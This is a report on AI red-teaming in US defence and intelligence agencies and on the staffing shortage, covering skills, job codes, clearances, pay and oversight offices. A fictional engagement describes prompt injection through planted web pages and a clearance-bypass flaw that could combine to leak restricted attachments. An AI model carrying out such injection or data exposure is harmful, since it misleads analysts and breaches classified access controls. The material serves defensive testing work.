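# AI red-teaming expertise in government: why qualified staff are scarce and how agencies could share them

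## What does an AI red team do in a defence or intelligence agency?

A red team plays the adversary against its own side's system or plan to expose weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems. Red teams that attack networks and software as a hostile intruder would are called cyber red teams.

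An AI red team tests an AI system, including the data, software and people around the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US government glossary, defines the activity as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods, including unforeseen behaviour and misuse. Defence and intelligence agencies have a particular reason to want such teams, because hostile states will keep trying to defeat their systems, but they have trouble staffing them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory commission that reported in March 2021, considered the skills scarce enough that agencies should think about pooling them.

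In the United States, the defence department buys and fields military AI, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is its central office for the technology. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect classified networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models.

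### Attacks and accidents

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. People in the military sometimes call it "counter AI". A failure that an attacker causes is called an intentional failure. Vassilev and colleagues give a well-known example from computer vision, in which someone slightly alters the image of a stop sign and the software classifies it as a speed limit sign.

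An unintentional failure occurs with no attacker present. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI Security*, describe an experimental US Air Force system, never deployed, for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. It was about 90 per cent accurate at first, but an Air Force official put its accuracy in field testing at "maybe about 25 percent". The training data showed missiles only at an oblique angle, and the system did badly on vertical ones.

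Vassilev and colleagues don't count plain inaccuracy of this kind as adversarial machine learning, but an AI red team in government usually looks for it as well as for deliberate attacks. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of the NSCAI's work, recommends red-teaming for both kinds of failure. A team therefore needs a wider range of people. A specialist in attacks on image classifiers might never think to test the detector on an upright missile, whereas someone who has worked with missiles probably would. The two kinds of failure also overlap in practice, since an enemy who learned of the detector's blind spot could exploit it without knowing any machine learning.

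### Testing a model, testing a system

People use "AI red-teaming" for two jobs that call for different testers. One is testing a general-purpose model before its developer releases it. The testers do not know who will use the model or for what, so they ask what it could help anyone do, and they may need chemists or virologists to judge whether its answers would help somebody build a weapon. If they find a problem, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. Most of CAISI's work on advanced models is of this kind.

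The other job is to test a particular system that an agency is about to use, with its own data, users and connections to other software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), points out that the same language model could serve as a creative writing assistant or summarise patient records, and that the second use carries far more risk. Testing the model alone would also miss flaws in the software around it. In one of the paper's cases, an AI service for processing video relied on an outdated software component, and an attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach the company's internal resources.

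A clean result on a model is therefore only weak evidence that a system built on it is secure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and argues that AI red-teaming should be a branch of cyber red-teaming, because real attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it runs through the model. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For the second job, at least, the paper's argument is stronger, because the agency will run the whole system and the enemy will attack all of it.

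### An engagement from start to finish

An engagement is one complete red-team job. The following example and its numbers are fictional. An intelligence agency has bought a chatbot for 300 analysts. The chatbot searches a store of classified reports and collected web pages, then drafts summaries with references. A commercial vendor supplies the language model, and a contractor has built the search software around it. Before the analysts rely on the chatbot, the agency brings in a red team of five people for six weeks.

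At the first meeting, the programme manager responsible for the chatbot, the red-team leader and a lawyer write the rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, how, when and with what safeguards. Sinha and colleagues write that in cyber practice these rules also settle who will be told about a flaw and when, and give legal protection to testers who act in good faith. Here the rules let the team pose as analysts and plant documents in a copy of the report store. The live store is off limits. If real classified text turns up outside the test network, everyone stops and calls a named security officer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends also writing down the criteria for success, such as a leak or a bypassed policy, so that nobody argues afterwards about what counted. A TAIRC blog post, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, raises the question of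 whether the version under test is the one the agency will use, with the same search functions and safety controls switched on. A mismatch can invalidate the whole exercise. In this case only the contractor knows, so one of its engineers joins the meeting.

The team next writes a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards, so the team leader asks several analysts what they would most hate to see. They name two things: a planted falsehood that reaches a policymaker under the agency's name, and a colleague reading reports above their clearance. A threat analyst who tracks foreign intelligence services then judges what is plausible. A foreign service could easily publish web pages that the agency will collect, and a bribed employee with an ordinary account could question the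 chatbot all day. The threat model also includes an honest analyst who is in a hurry and attacks nothing. Tools and methods that suit one of these cases can give misleading results for another. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential information. That tool would be a poor way to assess the risk that the same assistant will wreck digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

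The threat model also limits what the agency may conclude from the exercise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes specifications that match a red team's size, expertise, time and starting access to those of the opponent it imitates, from persistent non-state groups to well-resourced nation-states. Five people working for six weeks cannot match a well-resourced nation-state, and the programme manager should know this before reading the results.

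The team has to negotiate for access. An ordinary user account lets it find out what the bribed employee could do. It will find more flaws in six weeks if it also has the chatbot's logs, hidden instructions and source code, though few outsiders would start with so much. The vendor declines to hand over the model's internal parameters, which some mathematical attacks require, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well. A system administrator has to build a faithful copy of the chatbot on a classified network, and every tester needs clearance for the reports in it. The team also needs the vendor's help. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal The Next Wave, describes the AI Security Center that the agency's director set up in late 2023 and includes a fictional case of its own, in which an enemy corrupts the training data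 of a network alarm. The evaluation team in that case combines government and contract specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity with a few allied partners. A cleared employee of the manufacturer joins them because somebody has to know how the product works inside.

Testing fills most of the six weeks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends first using automated tools to generate candidate attacks in bulk, then having people look for attacks the tools miss, especially those that take several steps or depend on context. A machine-learning specialist runs the tools. This person has to know how language models fail, and to repeat each trial because the same input can produce different outputs on different days. A cyber specialist examines the search software, the accounts and the network. An intelligence analyst reads the summaries, since only someone who knows the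 subject can spot one that is subtly wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that a language model could grade outputs for hate speech well enough, but that they needed experts in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

By the fifth week the team has three findings. Text planted in a collected web page steered the summary in 11 of 50 trials. The search software ignores clearance markings on attachments, which is an ordinary programming mistake. The chatbot also tends to drop the word "unconfirmed" when it condenses a long report, even when nobody is attacking it.

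Finding those three flaws took three kinds of specialist, and there are few signs of such mixed teams in published research. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work or scanning of the surrounding software. The two professions seem to have developed separately, though papers are an imperfect guide to what government teams do in private.

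The team then has to write its report. Sinha and colleagues treat reporting as a shared duty: the red team demonstrates each flaw and argues fairly for its seriousness, while the host works on remedies. The writer must understand the agency's mission well enough to rank the findings and be able to explain them to a manager who has never trained a model. Because the weakness to planted text lies in the vendor's model, which other agencies may be using, someone must also decide whom else to warn. Fixing a flaw at one company does not ensure that others fix it. Sinha and colleagues recall that OpenAI patched its models after researchers reported a way to extract training data from them, yet Google later released models with the same vulnerability. In the fictional agency, a security officer must also work out what the vendor can be told without revealing what the agency collects.

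Other people fix the flaws that the red team finds, as at Microsoft, where the red team only identifies risks and the product teams fix them. The contractor corrects the clearance fault in a day and changes the display so that each source's confidence rating appears beside the summary. The planted text is harder to deal with because many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied doctored images that fool classifiers, but they have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model which takes in untrusted text may produce any output. A security architect therefore keeps web pages and classified reports in separate searches and labels every summary that draws on the web, which requires knowing how to contain a component that nobody can make safe. A senior official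 signs off on the remaining risk and has to understand that the flaw has been reduced but not removed.

The red team comes back for a few days to retest. Majumdar and colleagues insist on this step, including a check that the repairs have not created new problems, and say that red-teaming without it is merely a performance. The clearance fault has gone, and planted text now works in 2 of 50 trials. But a new filter hides some genuine reports in foreign languages, so the team refers that problem to the contractor. The team also turns its successful attacks into automatic tests for the contractor to run before every release, because a system that passed once may fail after a model upgrade. Four months later the vendor upgrades the model, and planted text works in 9 of 50 trials. Somebody who understands the original attack has to work out why, but the five testers are now busy on other projects.

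### How this differs from ordinary testing and from a benchmark

Test and evaluation (T&E) is a defence department's formal process for checking that a system works before and after it is fielded. American rules for AI-enabled systems include the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing. T&E staff start from a system's requirements, whereas a red team looks for failures that the requirements don't cover. For the fictional chatbot, T&E staff would measure how often it finds the right report, how quickly it answers and whether analysts can use it under realistic conditions.

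On paper, AI red-teaming is part of test and evaluation (T&E). The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing as one of several methods, and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, classes AI red-teaming as a subset of T&E. The two also inform each other. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the Air Force, T&E can test against threats that red-teaming has uncovered. Once the five testers have shown that a planted web page can steer a summary, T&E staff can check for it routinely without needing the same skills.

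A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It takes little effort to run, so an agency can compare ten models in an afternoon. But Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a benchmark measures only harms somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm and harms specific to one setting, such as the missing "unconfirmed", which no public benchmark would have tested for.

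That freedom makes a red team's results hard to interpret. They depend on who was on the team, how long they had and what they could access, whereas a benchmark score means roughly the same thing whoever runs the test. If the five testers had found nothing, the agency would have learned only that these people failed to break the chatbot in six weeks. That would be some reassurance, but well short of evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

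## Why are qualified AI red-teamers scarce?

Few people can both attack a machine-learning model and break into ordinary software, and fewer still also understand the military or intelligence work that a system supports. This is the best-supported explanation for the shortage. There is also good evidence that US government job categories barely cover the work, which probably makes people harder to train and keep. Citizenship and clearance rules certainly shrink the pool of candidates, though by an unknown amount. Low pay gets the most attention, but the evidence on it is mixed. The claims that secrecy and military rotation stop people from becoming experts are plausible but rest mostly on insiders' accounts.

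### An unusual mix of skills

Cyber red teams and AI red teams developed separately, and their published work still overlaps very little. In the review that Sinha and colleagues cite, described in the previous section, no cyber team attacked an AI component, and no AI paper reported the scoping and scanning that begin a cyber engagement. The AI papers also lacked two later stages of standard cyber practice, analysing the weaknesses found and breaking in through conventional software.

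Publishing habits may explain part of the gap, since a researcher with a new attack on a language model has little reason to describe the scoping meeting. The sorting may have widened it, because a paper about a mixed team that attacked a model could easily have been classified as AI. The paper reporting the gap also argues for merging the two fields, so a wide gap helps its case. Still, if mixed teams were common, a few would probably appear among the review's 168 papers.

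In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA who has managed such staff similarly calls expertise in both cybersecurity and machine learning "a rare combination in today's workforce". The essay gives no figures, but it puts some of the blame on organisations that keep their AI developers apart from their security teams, so that neither group learns the other's skills at work.

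Cybersecurity and machine-learning expertise are hard to combine because the two fields deal with different kinds of fault. A typical software flaw is an isolated mistake, such as failing to check a program's input, and a developer can often fix it with a small change to the code. A fault in a model may come from a few items in its training data and show up much later, in a rare situation, with no faulty line of code to find. Cyber specialists who move into AI have to get used to testing systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain. Machine-learning specialists who move into cybersecurity have to learn how intruders map a network and how to do the same without breaking anything.

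Poor tools make it harder for cyber red-teamers to move into AI red-teaming. In cyber work, they have free, well-maintained tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which automate many routine tasks. Sinha and colleagues describe the AI equivalents as mostly research code that nobody regularly maintains. Testers may therefore need the expertise to repair their tools as well as use them.

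Sinha and colleagues expect cyber red teams to adapt to AI as they did to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. If that happens, the shortage should ease as cyber specialists retrain. Machine learning may be harder to adapt to than cloud services were, though, because it requires a good deal of statistics that a cyber specialist may never have needed.

An agency can divide the necessary skills among several people. Majumdar and colleagues recommend multifunctional teams, and the fictional chatbot team in the previous section had separate specialists for machine learning, cyber and intelligence analysis. But someone has to notice when two modest flaws combine into a serious one. An attacker who combined two of that team's findings, the planted text and the ignored clearance markings, might be able to make the chatbot quote a restricted attachment to an analyst not authorized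 to see it. A machine-learning specialist and a cyber specialist who wrote up their findings separately could easily miss this.

Knowledge of the mission is scarce for a different reason. Agencies have thousands of people who know what a good intelligence summary looks like, but they have other jobs, and few outsiders can learn the subject before they are hired and cleared.

### Job categories that split the work

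An AI company can create a new job title quickly, whereas the US defence department (also called the Department of War since 2025) classifies its cyber jobs using a catalogue called the Cyber Workforce Framework. Each position has a code that determines which qualifications its holder needs. The department also uses the codes to calculate vacancy rates, turnover and hiring times for each kind of job.

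*DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026) describes the January 2026 version of the framework, which divides an AI red-teamer's work between two roles. The AI Test & Evaluation Specialist belongs to the data and AI workforce, which the CDAO manages, while the Red Team Specialist belongs with the people who carry out cyber operations, under a different office. The framework has no AI security role, so the department can count its vacancies for AI testers and for red-teamers, but not for people who do both.

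Red-teaming is a small part of the Defense Department's official AI tester role. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists 24 core tasks, one of which is to test AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic conditions. Most of the others are ordinary test and evaluation work, such as writing test plans, recording data and reporting deficiencies. The role requires knowledge of cyber threats and network security, but none of the listed skills involves breaking into systems.

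According to DoD Cyber Exchange's *DCWF Readiness Bulletin*, the Department of Defense approved a red-teamer role in its Cyber Workforce Framework only on 29 April 2025, some four decades after the NSA began using red teams. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reports that the framework had 79 roles in November 2026, up from 76 a year earlier. In the spring the department had been considering three new roles: information systems security officer, data engineer and analytic support officer. Those three would account for the whole increase, so an AI security role has probably not been added.

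Training has been slow to follow. Isnor gives 15 February 2028 as the deadline for basic qualification in the data and AI roles. Red Team Specialists have until February 2027. The department has matched 214 government courses to its roles in cybersecurity, information technology and supporting work such as management, but the list covers neither the AI testers nor the red-teamers. Vincent reports that AI will become a compulsory part of training for all the department's cybersecurity roles. A general course could help a cyber red-teamer recognise a model worth attacking, but is unlikely to teach anyone how to attack it.

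Civilian agencies and many private employers use a different catalogue, the NICE framework, from the US standards agency NIST. It distinguishes work roles, which are jobs with a list of tasks, from competency areas, which are subjects that people in many jobs might need to know. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists AI security as a competency area, with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. Its description covers understanding AI systems and using them securely rather than attacking them. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) adds only one work role, for supply-chain risk. A student who wants to become an AI red-teamer can therefore use the framework to find subjects to study, but it has no work role for that job.

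The delay is understandable, because it is difficult to write an official qualification for a job when the people doing it don't agree on what it includes. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who are researchers at Microsoft, argue that the meaning of AI red-teaming remains fuzzy because its practices and organisation are still forming. They also note that a company's own red-teamers may have little training in languages, history or law, and that employers do not reward such knowledge. Their essay offers observations from related work, not the results of a particular study.

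The official documents show fairly clearly that the job categories are missing. It is only an inference that their absence causes the shortage, and the large technology companies set up AI red teams without waiting for an official list of roles. The categories probably matter more for keeping staff than for hiring the first few. A cyber operator who spends four years attacking AI systems may have no recognised next job, and a promotion board may not know how to judge the experience.

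### Citizenship and clearances

The War Force, a 2026 campaign to hire engineers for the defence department, accepts only US citizens who can obtain and keep a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, an announcement from OPM, the government's personnel office. The government grants clearances, which allow people to see classified information, after investigating their backgrounds.

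The citizenship rule excludes many capable people, since foreign nationals make up a large share of those who study and work in machine learning in the United States. It probably excludes a larger share of machine learning specialists, whom existing cyber red teams lack, than of offensive security specialists. Many people in offensive security learned it in the armed forces or an intelligence agency and have held a clearance before, while machine learning developed largely in universities and companies that recruit from all over the world.

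Clearance investigations can also take months, and a candidate with another offer may not wait. Even the ordinary hiring steps are slow. AFCEA's *Forging the Future* (2026), a set of slides from a Pentagon presentation, gives an average of 75 days to hire a civilian for a cyber job and describes this as an improvement. Once hired, people usually have to work where the classified computers are. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a job posting for the defence department and other agencies, lists its vacancies in Washington, rules out remote work and allows telework only in situations such as bad weather and office closures.

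An agency can partly solve this problem by building an unclassified copy of a system and filling it with invented reports. Specialists without clearances could then attack the model and the software. But they couldn't tell whether the system mishandles the agency's real reports, and the agency may not even want them to know how the system works.

### Pay

Officials often say the shortage exists because government cannot match private salaries. Fortune (2025) reported that the Tech Force, a two-year federal programme for engineers, expected to pay between $150,000 and $200,000 a year. Most of its jobs are at grades GS-13 and GS-14, near the top of the government's fifteen-grade pay scale. The law caps salaries on that scale at a little under $200,000. Agencies can pay special rates for hard-to-fill jobs, but these add little for a specialist already close to the cap. Leading AI companies can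 offer experienced people far more, much of it in shares.

Government agencies also compete with AI developers for red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues describe strong financial and regulatory incentives for developers to set up red teams quickly, and note that smaller firms may be unable to afford one.

Yet many technical people do work for the government. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge et al., 2021) found that public administration was the third-largest employer of technical AI talent in the United States, with about 8 per cent of the total, and that national security accounted for roughly 3 per cent. These figures use a broad definition of talent and come from a 2018 census survey, before the boom in language models pushed up salaries. More recently, the Tech Force, which pays federal rates, had about 500 engineers in place by November 2026, according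 to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). Few of them are likely to be AI red-teamers, but their recruitment suggests that some engineers will accept a federal salary.

Low pay may hurt retention more than recruitment. According to Fortune, the Tech Force's partner companies, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, have promised to consider its engineers for jobs afterwards. That makes two years in government more attractive to young engineers, but it also makes it easier for them to leave about when the agency has finished training them.

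Some posts are empty because of hiring freezes rather than salaries or skills. Isnor notes that the defence department froze hiring in February 2025 and did not give its cyber workforce a blanket exemption until September.

### Skills that age, and work behind closed doors

An AI red-teamer's knowledge goes out of date quickly. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that a new class of models, which reason through a problem before answering, emerged early that year. A tester who had spent 2024 learning how to manipulate chatbots then had to find out which of the old methods still worked and whether attackers could exploit the reasoning itself. The defence department requires staff in its cyber roles to spend 20 hours a year, or half a working week, keeping up with technology and hostile tactics.

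Some of what a red-teamer knows stays useful much longer than the rest. Doctored images still fool image classifiers after more than a decade of research, the ordinary software around a model fails in familiar ways, and the habit of asking what an enemy wants is useful for a whole career. Knowledge of particular attacks and tools goes out of date much sooner. An experienced tester can therefore probably catch up after a year away, but someone who has learned only a set of techniques may have to start again.

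Secrecy makes it harder for government researchers to keep up with AI. *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in South Korea, where defence researchers build combat simulations on networks with no connection to the internet. To bring in a publicly available model, they must get approval from numerous officials and prove that the files carry no risk of viruses or hacking, and they take the blame if something goes wrong. As a result, the paper argues, they stick to familiar methods, rebuild basic software they could have downloaded, and lose touch with outside researchers.

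Several of the paper's contributors have worked at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, so they presumably know these networks well, but they give no measurements of the delay. They are also writing about people who build AI for simulations. A red team might well be hindered more, because it depends on recent attacks, which usually appear first in open research, and its tools are often unmaintained research code that a security official would be right to worry about. Its members may also be unable to publish their findings, which makes it harder to build a reputation or get comments from leading experts.

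### Rotation

Armed forces rotate officers between posts, partly to prepare them for senior command. Lee and colleagues say that in South Korea officers move on too soon to acquire sufficient expertise in AI, and that defence projects suffer from the lack of continuity. If an officer has a three-year posting to an AI red team and needs the first year to learn the work, the team gets two useful years before it has to train a replacement.

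This cause is the least well supported. Lee and colleagues devote one paragraph to it and give no data on how long officers stay or how much they know when they leave, and South Korea's practice may differ from other countries'. It also applies mainly to uniformed staff, because a civilian can stay in one job for twenty years. However, a Tech Force engineer on a two-year term poses much the same problem as an officer.

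Rotating staff can even help if they keep doing related work. Mark Gorak, the Pentagon official Vincent quotes, lists rotations with industry among the department's remedies for its cyber shortage. An officer who spent a year on a company's AI red team would come back with newer methods than they could have learned on a classified network. The harm comes when the officer's next job is unrelated, such as running a supply depot.

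### How the losses multiply

Any one of these obstacles might be tolerable, but together they can eliminate almost everyone in a large pool of candidates, because each removes a share of those who remain. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Has solid training in machine learning | (starting pool) | 10,000 |
| Can also break into ordinary software | 1 in 20 | 500 |
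| Is a citizen | 3 in 5 | 300 |
| Would accept the pay and the location | 1 in 5 | 60 |
| Gets a clearance and is still available | 4 in 5 | 48 |
| Knows the mission or can learn it in time | 1 in 4 | 12 |

Twelve people would fill two teams of five. Admitting foreign nationals would raise the total only to 20, because most candidates in the example are already citizens. If one in ten machine-learning specialists learned to break into software, the total would double to 24, and training more of them could raise it further.

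In this example, at least, requiring every skill in one person rules out far more candidates than the pay or the clearance process does. If the agency split the skills between colleagues, so that its machine-learning specialists didn't also need to know how to break into systems, 240 of them would meet the remaining conditions. Each team would then need a cyber specialist too, but agencies already employ them.

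The arithmetic is correct only if the conditions are independent, which is unlikely. If people who can break into software have often served in the armed forces, perhaps nine in ten of the 500 would be citizens, and the final figure would be 18. The figure could also be lower than estimated, because people with the rarest mix of skills probably receive the best private offers, and fewer than one in five of them might accept a government salary.

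### Talent already inside the department

Gehlhaus and colleagues, at Georgetown University's CSET and the research organisation MITRE, think the defence department already employs many people with AI skills, or with skills close enough that a little training would do, but fails to identify, value or use them. They interviewed 31 experts, 28 from the armed services and three from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They also analysed federal personnel records for 12 civilian occupations from 2016 to 2020, along with the census survey and data from LinkedIn. Four of the country's ten largest employers of computer and information research scientists belonged to the national security community.

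The interviews showed that each service looked for AI talent in its own way. Some relied on word of mouth, some assumed that anyone in a technical career field would do, and one approach used machine learning to search personnel files for signs of digital skills. Because the services had no common definition of AI talent, a commander who needed a specialist had no reliable way to find one in another unit.

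The study has limits, which Gehlhaus and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They found interviewees partly through their own contacts and did not treat them as representative, and 21 of the 31 came from the Army or the Air Force. The personnel records cover only civilians, because no comparable data on uniformed staff were public, so the claim that much of the talent is in uniform rests on interviews. The definition of the AI workforce is also very broad. It includes programme managers and purchasing staff, and its technical side includes electrical and aerospace engineers who could move into AI with some training. Such people can be very useful to an AI project, but most of them could not attack an AI system.

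Even so, the argument has some force for red-teaming, because people already in the department have met the hardest administrative requirements. They are citizens or otherwise eligible for their posts, they have accepted the pay, many have clearances, and they know the mission. In the invented example, suppose a service has 1,000 people with solid training in machine learning, and one in 20 of them, or 50 people, can also break into software. If commanders agree to release half of those 50, the service has 25 candidates, about twice as many as came from the outside pool of 10,000.

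Since 2021, the department has gained a single list of official AI roles for all the services. According to the AFCEA slides, it has also identified and coded 97 per cent of its civilian cyber positions and 90 per cent of the personnel. But in September 2026 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was still calling for better use of its "fantastically skilled people" (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). Under Isnor's timetable, the services do not have to report on qualifications in the data and AI roles until the cycle that begins in October 2027.

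The codes will solve only part of the problem, because they record a person's current job. A logistics officer who wrote a doctoral thesis on fooling image classifiers still has a logistics code. Gorak's recruitment plans may be more useful. Vincent reports that at the FedTalks summit in November 2026, Gorak said he does not care about candidates' degrees or years of experience, and wants to give them timed tests of the job's tasks on a cyber range (a practice network). If the department offered the same test to people already in service, with an AI system among the targets, the logistics officer could take it.

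## How large is the shortage in the US government?

There appears to be no public count of the AI red-teamers in the US government or of the vacancies for them. The defence department has not finished identifying its AI staff of any kind, so it is unlikely to know how many of them can red-team a model. The available figures cover related groups, such as weapons testers, cyber red teams and the officials who oversee the responsible use of AI. These figures suggest that the government has little spare capacity for testing AI. They are much weaker evidence that qualified candidates are scarce, because the administration chose to cut many of the posts and freeze hiring for others.

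### Why there is no count

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the defence department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. The department had described the AI work roles and identified some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not assigned responsibility or set a timeline for the remaining steps, which included entering codes for the roles in its personnel systems and developing a qualification programme.

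GAO made three recommendations, and the department partly agreed with all of them. The first two were to assign responsibility for finishing the count and to set a timeline for it. In August 2024 the department replied that it would code the AI roles by September 2026 and complete the related changes by the end of March 2027, but that it needed more money. It had sent no further information by September 2025, and both recommendations remained open. The third was to make the department's personnel plan consistent with its strategy for AI staff, which GAO considers partly done. The newer plan includes trial schemes for recruiting AI talent, but it still uses loose terms such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", which also cover many people who are not AI specialists.

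According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO still listed its recommendations on the AI workforce as open in May 2026. Even if every AI position were coded, the codes would not show how many people work as AI red-teamers, because red-teamers have no code of their own. Civilian agencies have a similar problem. In a government-wide review, GAO recommended establishing or updating an occupational series, the federal label for a line of work, to cover AI positions. A count of federal employees would also miss contractors, and intelligence agencies would probably keep their numbers secret.

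The size of the shortage depends on the amount of work as well as the number of workers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate October 2026 report with the same main title, gives a rough idea of the amount of work. CDAO officials told GAO that the defence department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but they thought the true number was probably higher.

Suppose a team of five can complete seven engagements a year, each about as long as the fictional six-week chatbot test. Red-teaming all 378 uses once a year would take 54 teams, or 270 people. If only one use in ten were risky enough to need a full engagement, the work would take six teams, or 30 people. These rates are invented, but the ninefold difference comes entirely from deciding which systems need a red team. Nobody can calculate a shortage until the department makes that decision and counts the qualified people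 it already has.

Officials who buy AI offer some more direct evidence that expertise is missing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) draws on interviews with officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. All five agencies had trouble with access to experts, early testing and continuous evaluation, so the difficulty extends well beyond the military. But the missing experts could be specialists in medical imaging as easily as red-teamers, and GAO did not measure how many were missing.

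### Three posts filled out of ten

The October 2026 report is mainly about Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO division that runs this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The division's seven vacancies out of ten posts may not reflect a shortage of qualified people. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured. An office that isn't trying to hire can have a high vacancy rate however many good candidates there are. The ten posts also weren't red-team posts, and one was for an AI ethicist.

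The vacancies still matter to red-teaming, because somebody has to decide whether a system needs a red team and pass on what the team learns. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to build trust in AI through assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring, and to remove policy obstacles. A council that was supposed to coordinate Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped with problems they faced during that gap. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

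In the summer of 2025, GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes, four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. An office that has not identified risks is unlikely to ask for a red team. GAO acknowledges that these ten hand-picked cases cannot show how common such gaps are.

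Some obstacles in the survey would remain even if the division were fully staffed. Bot Mutiny cites a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and an Air Force response that vendors revealed too little about their models. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but both were still open in late October.

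### The CDAO loses rank and staff

The restructuring that held up hiring began on 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary of Defence Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering. The head of the CDAO had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) calls the change "an effective demotion".

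Feinberg said the move was meant to bring AI strategy, development and use under one official, connect research more closely with operations, and deliver new systems faster. Supporters said it would help AI get from the laboratory to the battlefield. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the CDAO's predecessor, thought the armed forces would conclude that AI was no longer a priority. Both could be right. Research engineers might work more easily with the CDAO, while a service that didn't want an outside red team might find it easier to refuse the CDAO.

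The office has also lost many of its leaders. Its chief, Douglas Matty, left in December 2025 to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, would run the office until the department hired a successor. DefenseScoop also named several senior officials who had left earlier that year, including the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, whose work was probably the closest to testing. One official called the organisation "clearly in crisis" and said that some people had left under the administration's workforce cuts and others by choice. DefenseScoop reported that, according to budget documents for fiscal 2026, the post of chief technology officer no longer existed.

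These reports name leaders and mention technical staff, but they give no total and do not identify any departing red-teamers, so they are better evidence of disruption than of lost testing skill. The disruption could still harm a shared red team, which would need a senior official to defend its budget and persuade projects to accept it. Mapes said in May 2026 that the CDAO wanted to concentrate on services that benefit the whole department, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes was talking about data platforms, but a shared red team would also be such a service.

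### Cuts to the operational test office

The largest documented cut to testing staff was at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983. The office oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to be reduced from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support. He expected to save $300 million a year. The order followed an internal review that he said had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

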